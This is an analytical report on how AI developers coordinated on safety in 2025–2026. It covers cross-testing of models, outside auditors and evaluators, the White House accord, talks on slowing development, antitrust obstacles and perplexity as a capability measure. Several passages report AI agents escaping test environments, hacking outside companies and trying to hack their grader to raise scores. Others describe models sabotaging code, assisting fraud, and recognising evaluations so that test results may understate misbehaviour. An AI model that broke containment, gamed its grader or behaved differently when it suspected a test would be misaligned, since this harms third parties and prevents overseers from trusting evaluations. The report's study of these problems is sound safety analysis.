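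Some of the differences came from the grading. OpenAI used an automatic grader, which often failed a model for redirecting a harmful request towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing. When a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against certain tenants, Sonnet 4 refused and passed, while Opus 4 told him which lawful criteria to use and failed. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models. After OpenAI's staff read many of the answers, they concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two best models came from grading errors.

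Anthropic's marking had a similar weakness, because it relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations. Its testing tools also worked poorly with OpenAI's interface, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

### What the companies learned about each other

The exercise most resembles cross-understanding in these disagreements. Each company learned what the other counts as a failure without having to adopt the other's view. OpenAI found that Anthropic tests for whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality and gratitude, which OpenAI does not prioritise in its own tests.

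OpenAI also found that a fair comparison can leave out a safeguard. Its models accept a separate message from the developer who builds a product on them. Claude models have no equivalent, so OpenAI left these messages out. In one test, the models had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. When OpenAI restored the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 improved greatly to above 0.75.

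Neither company measured how well it understood the other, though this would take little effort. Each could mark the same hundred answers and predict the other's marks, much as Pearsall and Venkataramani tested their climbers. The exercise also didn't cover what test result would make each company delay a model, which is the most useful thing for a rival to know.

Publishing the results did fairly little harm to either company, since customers could already use all six models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it repeatedly notes in its report that GPT-5 does better. A company would find it harder to publish results on a model it still hopes to sell for a year.

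The rivalry continued that summer, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, which forbid using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety tests. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that collaboration on safety testing was becoming more important.

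OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a second exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to agreeing on one. Developers can also test a rival's released models without asking. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Such work can expose a competitor's failures, but it doesn't show how the competitor would have judged them.

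### What outside testers get to see

Knowledge about AI risk is spread across several groups. Developers know how they train their models and what they use them for internally. Government testers may know more about what spies and terrorists can already do. Independent researchers often invent the tests, as Apollo did for OpenAI. This could work as transactive memory, but outsiders mostly get what developers choose to give them.

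The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has unusually good access to developers' systems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI non-public details of its safeguards and turned some of them off for testing. AISI also gets access to some models before release, and in December 2026 it published a finding about a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI can name the model and describe its findings in general terms, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

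But AISI sees much less of how developers use their own models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI compared the simulation with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Records from inside an AI company would have been a better comparison.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, accepts model access and computing power from developers but no payment, according to a short profile titled *METR*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, since its work on them had been informal pilots.

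METR later saw more when it reviewed Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on the danger that Opus 4 might act against people's wishes. Anthropic removed passages that could help with misuse or reveal commercial secrets before publishing the report, but METR read them, and Anthropic published METR's review with the report. A rival could therefore learn what METR thought of the evidence without seeing the secrets. This is close to what developer A needed to warn B, except that the report covered a model already on sale.

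Access can also limit what a tester may publish. METR disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 because METR had received sensitive information. Requiring approval is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything else. METR needs no such approval to analyse data that a developer has published, such as the OpenAI training-loss figures it analysed in November 2026.

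Researchers without an agreement are freer to publish but have less access. They generally work with released models, through the public interface and under the developer's terms. Good tests are also becoming expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a proper test of hacking ability would require software flaws nobody has published. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

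Shared tools help a little. AISI built its simulation on Petri, a testing program that Anthropic released for anyone to use. Other developers and researchers who use it can compare their methods without a formal agreement or legal approval, though they may still disagree about what counts as a bad result.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

In 2026 the US government pressed developers to let more outsiders review their models. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. Outsiders can hardly judge how strict a review is if they don't know what it covers.

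On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for AI) with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

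The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up their own teams for monitoring model safety and to bring in outside auditors for the same job. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also mentions board reviews in January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

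SpaceX signed the accord but is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign. A possible law may also give the companies a reason to comply, which would otherwise have to come from a common goal.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, which is an odd order. Six auditors could each start with a different idea of what to check, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown how differently two competent teams can grade the same model. The reported deadlines also cover hiring, standards and board reviews, but not publication of the auditors' findings.

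An audit can cover more than tests of a finished model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to assess a company's safety and security practices, with secure access to information it does not publish. Auditors with that access could check whether a company follows its own rules, which METR and AISI can rarely do.

### Whether a trusted tester can replace trust between rivals

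Rival developers may not need to trust each other if they all trust the same outside tester. The tester could check developer A's warning to developer B without passing A's secrets on to B.

B would first want to know who pays the tester or who can deny it access. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the contract. METR takes no fees, but a developer could still give it less time or weaker access next year. Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence and science.

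The post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* attracted a long dispute over whether evaluators end up serving the companies they test. One reply pointed out that evaluators' work had often helped to get AI regulations passed. Evaluators could be doing both, since a tester can inform lawmakers and also make a developer look more closely supervised than it is.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this dependence matters and can be reduced. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some auditors to be assigned to factories at random and paid from a common pool, and for some of their readings to be checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their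 pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The six AI companies could still try the same arrangement, although a pollution reading is much easier to check than a judgement about a model.

Unequal access would also make rivals suspicious. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with the same body in 2024, when it had another name. Such agreements do not guarantee that every company hands over an equally early version or allows equally deep tests. If company A gives the tester a month and company B gives it three days, the tester will probably find more wrong with A's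 model, which would put A at a disadvantage for being more open.

Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies lobbied for government requirements to also cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. The two companies have a fair argument, because a company that waits for a test loses time to one that does not. They would also gain if the rules slowed the companies trying to catch up.

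No existing tester is likely to have everyone's trust. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese developer would have good reason not to show it an unreleased model. AISI belongs to Britain, a close American ally. Even an excellent audit of all six signatories would leave them uncertain about Chinese developers.

Test results are harder to trust when a model suspects it is being tested, even if the tester is honest and has full access. AISI found that the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Such a model may behave the same way outside a test, but the tester can't assume that it does.

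Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times. The model suspects a test in 960 runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in two of the other 40. The tester records a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 per cent, but the rate when the model suspects nothing is 5 per cent, 25 times as high. If B's model is less suspicious than A's, it may look more dangerous only because it hides less of its misbehaviour. B could then reasonably object to the comparison, even if the tester carried it out fairly.

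Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often in AISI's simulation than in Petri. To build better simulations, testers will probably need access to records of how developers actually use their models. Developers may also have to tell testers when a model was trained on similar tests.

Testing a model just before release may be too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios. A developer can use a powerful model to write code or do research for months before selling it, and the model could cause harm in that time. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not deployed safeguards for this internal use. An auditor who works inside the company all year could notice missing safeguards that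 an auditor who receives only a finished model could not.

A tester can also vouch only for what it is allowed to check. No test of A's model would show B whether A's announced delay was real. Someone would have to inspect A's computers, confirm that training had stopped, and have permission to tell B. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety thresholds. The accord's auditors will have the narrower job of monitoring the safety of the models of the company that hired them.

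## The 2026 talks among AI developers on slowing down

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division said within nine hours of each other that AI development should slow down. On 15 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This was probably the closest rival developers had publicly come to agreeing on a danger and what to do about it. On 18 September, some of their customers sued them over it.

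### Models that left their tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Meta confirmed a case in August and Google confirmed one in September, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

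Anthropic found a fault in its test setup. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company's incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

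### The petition and the essay

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter, which warns that developers may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The letter also says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to act alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the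 others do.

The employees' companies were involved too. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also called, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), for all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Days later, an Anthropic employee resigned and said industry leaders were "gambling with our lives", according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

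In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which, by his account, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

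Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm this. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

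He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed early that afternoon. In the evening Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed to be worked out. Berkowitz (2026) gives this timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* and adds that Altman had ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do.

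On 15 September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters about the weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google. The other two companies did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal.

### A common diagnosis, up to a point

The companies agreed that the incidents were a warning to all of them. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the OpenAI incident as one company's failure, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities similarly came to see an accident at one plant as a threat to all. The AI companies also had a political reason for this view. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

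The leaders stressed different concerns, however. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities. Amodei's main concern was whether developers could get the models to behave as intended. The two views are compatible, but they suggest different uses of the extra time. If the main problem is weak defences outside the companies, a developer could keep training new models and delay only their release while others repair their systems. If the main problem is the models' behaviour, training has to slow down too, because the agents in these incidents caused damage during tests.

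In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how anyone would carry it out. The public statements can't show whether the leaders have the same thing in mind, a weakness they share with the agree-or-disagree questionnaires in team research.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one fairly specific remedy, outside evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This remedy puts some burden on both companies but does not change which of them is ahead.

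The companies disagreed more about remedies that would affect their businesses differently. In July, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic published its own position three days later. Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and warned about misuse, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models that customers can't download, so its view of the danger matches its commercial interest.

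*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to join an "AI OPEC". OPEC is the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production together. Yet Zuckerberg's chief scientist had signed the petition. Researchers at rival companies may agree more with each other about the danger than with the executives who decide what their companies do.

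The form of a slowdown also affects who gains from it. Suppose developer A's models score 100 on a capability scale, developer B's models score 80, and both normally gain 10 points a month.

| Rule | A reaches 110 | B reaches 110 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | After 1 month | After 3 months |
| Both gain at most 2 points a month | After 5 months | After 15 months |
| Nobody may go above 110 | After 1 month, then waits | After 3 months, level with A |

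A speed limit lengthens A's lead from two months to ten, while a ceiling removes it. A and B could therefore agree completely about the danger and still support different rules.

Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was widely thought to be ahead, so this is the kind of rule a leader would be expected to prefer. It may also be the only kind a leader would sign. (OpenAI put forward limits of a different sort in November.)

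### Whether the alarm serves the leaders

Critics of the companies suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had conceded part of this in the essay, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China.

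The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. Open-weight models are the generics in this comparison. An outside test may cost a company like Anthropic very little relative to its revenue but be more than a small competitor can afford.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises an objection that doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and doubts even more that the leading company should set the pace.

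Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, when he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. He said that whether regulation helps or restrains incumbents depends on its content (reported in Fortune, 2026). At the end of November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also argued that a safety-minded company does more good when it leads, because others then feel more pressure to copy it, though he acknowledged that leading also speeds up the field.

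The critics are right that the companies have interests at stake, but that doesn't show that the danger is invented. Several of the companies disclosed failures of their own models, which could put customers off, though it can also advertise how capable the models are. The support of OpenAI and SpaceX is evidence against the idea that a slowdown would help only Anthropic, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it would help all the large developers at the expense of newcomers.

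Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. OpenAI made sacrifices when it paused training and postponed its listing, and Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. But Sacks had asked for more than that, and Amodei himself wrote that month that everything was "happening faster", so the companies had at most partly met the challenge.

### Why an agreement to pause is the hardest case

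Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists ways developers might usefully cooperate: testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, writing technical standards and agreeing to pause. He thinks most of this might well survive in court, depending on the details. But he suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

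Pausing is different because it limits what the companies produce. An agreement among competitors to restrict output, such as carmakers agreeing to build fewer cars, is a classic violation of the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily treat it as illegal per se.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s, an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so it did not consider whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

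In a second article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer stops work on it. The other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on who decides that work should stop.

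| Who decides on the pause | What ties the developers together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | One developer's failed test stops the others' work | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| The developers, by formal agreement | Promises to each other | High, possibly illegal per se |
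| Congress, by law | A legal duty | Largely gone |

The low-risk version of a pause is also the weakest. Anthropic has said that a company pausing alone would change little except who was in front. An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, checks that everyone has stopped and consequences for anyone who hasn't. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. A lawyer could reduce the legal risk by making the terms vaguer, but then no developer could be sure that the others had stopped.

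A promise in OpenAI's charter comes closer to teamwork than anything in the 2026 talks. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-minded project if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the other company's consent to help. Felstead thinks keeping the promise might therefore violate the Sherman Act.

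Even an offer to cooperate can create antitrust risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. The company's chief executive had described, on a public call with analysts, the terms on which it would stop undercutting its only competitor. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not agreed to anything. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Like Valassis, Anthropic said publicly what it would do if its competitors did it too, although its statement was about safety rather than prices.

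Antitrust penalties make companies cautious. A customer who wins a case can collect three times the damage suffered, and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal agencies decide. The state lawmakers who wrote to the developers on 4 September were therefore asking for an agreement that might lead their own states to sue the developers.

### A waiver, a bill and a lawsuit

Amodei's essay described some forms of coordination on pace as "legally challenging", and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman and Lehane said OpenAI did not need one. The two companies disagreed less than this suggests, because they were talking about different kinds of coordination. OpenAI said it could work with competitors on "safety", which could mean exchanging incident reports and test methods. Amodei also wanted developers to limit how fast they improve their models, and the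 serious legal risk comes from limits of that kind.

OpenAI's position has some support among lawyers. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, give developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. One is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific plan before they carry it out. Developers could also use a federal law that protects joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages. But this law expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not cover a pause.

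The Trump administration was hostile to the waiver. On 14 September, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", although two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. A permit to limit progress together might keep out many more competitors than a permit to exchange warnings would.

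Left-leaning critics reached a similar conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to organise safety talks without an exemption.

The antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty without creating an exemption. They used to publish guidelines on how competitors may collaborate, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In the first half of 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to issue new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

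The bill by Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about certain dangers, including attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American models. A similar exemption has existed since 2015 for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. The bill would give firmer protection to much of what members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, but it would not make a joint slowdown lawful.

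The bill's status is unclear. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed person who said that senators had added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that they later lost it. No report of its passage had appeared by early December. The bill was competing with dozens of other AI bills that members had introduced, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

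On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as people who pay for the companies' chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

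Each remark is awkward for a defendant. Asking for a waiver implies that the plan might be illegal without one, and refusing to wait for it can sound like a decision to go ahead anyway. But the consumers still have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and three executives who praise a competitor's essay on the day it appears may have read it and responded without coordinating. The private talks Lehane described are stronger evidence of contact, though he said they were about safety. The consumers must also show that they lost something, which will be difficult if the models they pay for kept improving as fast as before.

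In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of "a long history" of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. Another thought the developers had already proved they lack the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead. A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that the agencies have no expertise in safety and might then be asked to weigh other social goals the same way.

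The Chamber represents businesses and quotes only seven answers, without names, so this is not a survey of the profession. Still, the answers give developers some idea of what to expect. Even experts who accept that cooperation on safety can be genuine want to keep the power to punish sham cooperation.

### When talking is the evidence

Team researchers would probably advise the developers to hold planning sessions, tell each other what they intend to do and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Planning sessions usually carry little risk within a team, but if competitors met to discuss when to release new models, the minutes could be used to prove a conspiracy.

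The law restricts some subjects more than others. In the invented ratings, developers A and B agreed almost completely about the technology but misread each other's conduct. They can discuss the technology with fairly little legal risk, for instance by comparing how their models behave in tests. It is legally riskier to discuss the conduct they misread, such as whether A really means to delay a model and what B will do if A does. If they are cautious about the law, their talks will therefore probably improve their already good shared understanding of the technology and leave the dangerous misreadings uncorrected.

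An AI developer's lawyers would have good reason to stop it from telling rivals that it had paused a training run, because customers could sue it for coordinating with a competitor. The American and Soviet navies did not face this risk when a captain signalled that his carrier would hold its course. Airlines can be sued, but the regulator is present when they agree on safety measures, and those measures don't reduce the number of flights.

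Fear of a lawsuit can also make honest messages less informative. An executive who expects a message to be quoted in court will write it partly for the judge, so the recipient has to work out how much of the wording reflects the sender's plans and how much reflects legal advice. The September lawsuit gives executives a clear reason to be more guarded than Amodei and Altman were.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by acting separately. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without asking for anything in return, and OpenAI chose to follow, so neither needed an agreement. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more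 interested in the practice. Imitation can spread a practice that attracts staff or customers, but it is less likely to spread a slowdown, because the company that goes first loses time to everyone who doesn't follow.

In the same essay, Amodei outlines a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. Developers that slowed down because a statute required it would not be conspiring with their competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In June, Felstead had called this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

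## The dispute over a common measure of AI capability

To set a limit on AI progress, Congress or the developers need a way to measure it. OpenAI proposed a measure in November 2026. Within two weeks, Anthropic had published its own results on that measure and given reasons not to rely on it alone.

Pachocki (2026) opened the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and released OpenAI's own scores. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded this into a larger proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show enough safeguards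 before passing each one.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The two executives did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

### How perplexity works

Given part of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity depends only on the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. The lower that probability, the greater the model's "surprise", which researchers measure in bits. A probability of 1/2 means 1 bit of surprise, 1/4 means 2 bits and 1/8 means 3 bits.

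If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, its surprise is 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI reports loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It measures loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do.

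The score depends on how a company splits up the text. Models predict tokens, which are often fragments of words, and companies divide words differently. Suppose another company splits the same four words into eight pieces, and its model gives the whole text the same probability as before, 1 in 128. The total surprise is still 7 bits, but the average over eight pieces is 0.875 bits and the perplexity is 1.8, even though the two models predicted the text equally well. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warns against comparing scores across vocabularies for this reason. Companies could avoid the problem by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters.

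The choice of text is harder to standardise. Routine computer code is full of repeated patterns, so it is easier to predict than a poem. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code makes a good test because a model will score too well on text it saw in training. But competitors can't run their own models on OpenAI's code or check its results.

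Anthropic also uses its own code as a test set. A model that has learned a company's habits from the rest of its code will probably predict the hidden part better than a competitor's model would, so swapping test sets would not make the comparison entirely fair. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Even the steepness of a curve can mislead, because splitting text into twice as many pieces halves both the loss and its yearly fall.

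### OpenAI's case for the measure

Pachocki argues that most methods used to build AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. If he is right, perplexity is a fairly direct measure of progress, because it measures how well a model predicts data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91 and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

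Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. And it reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. California's AI law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

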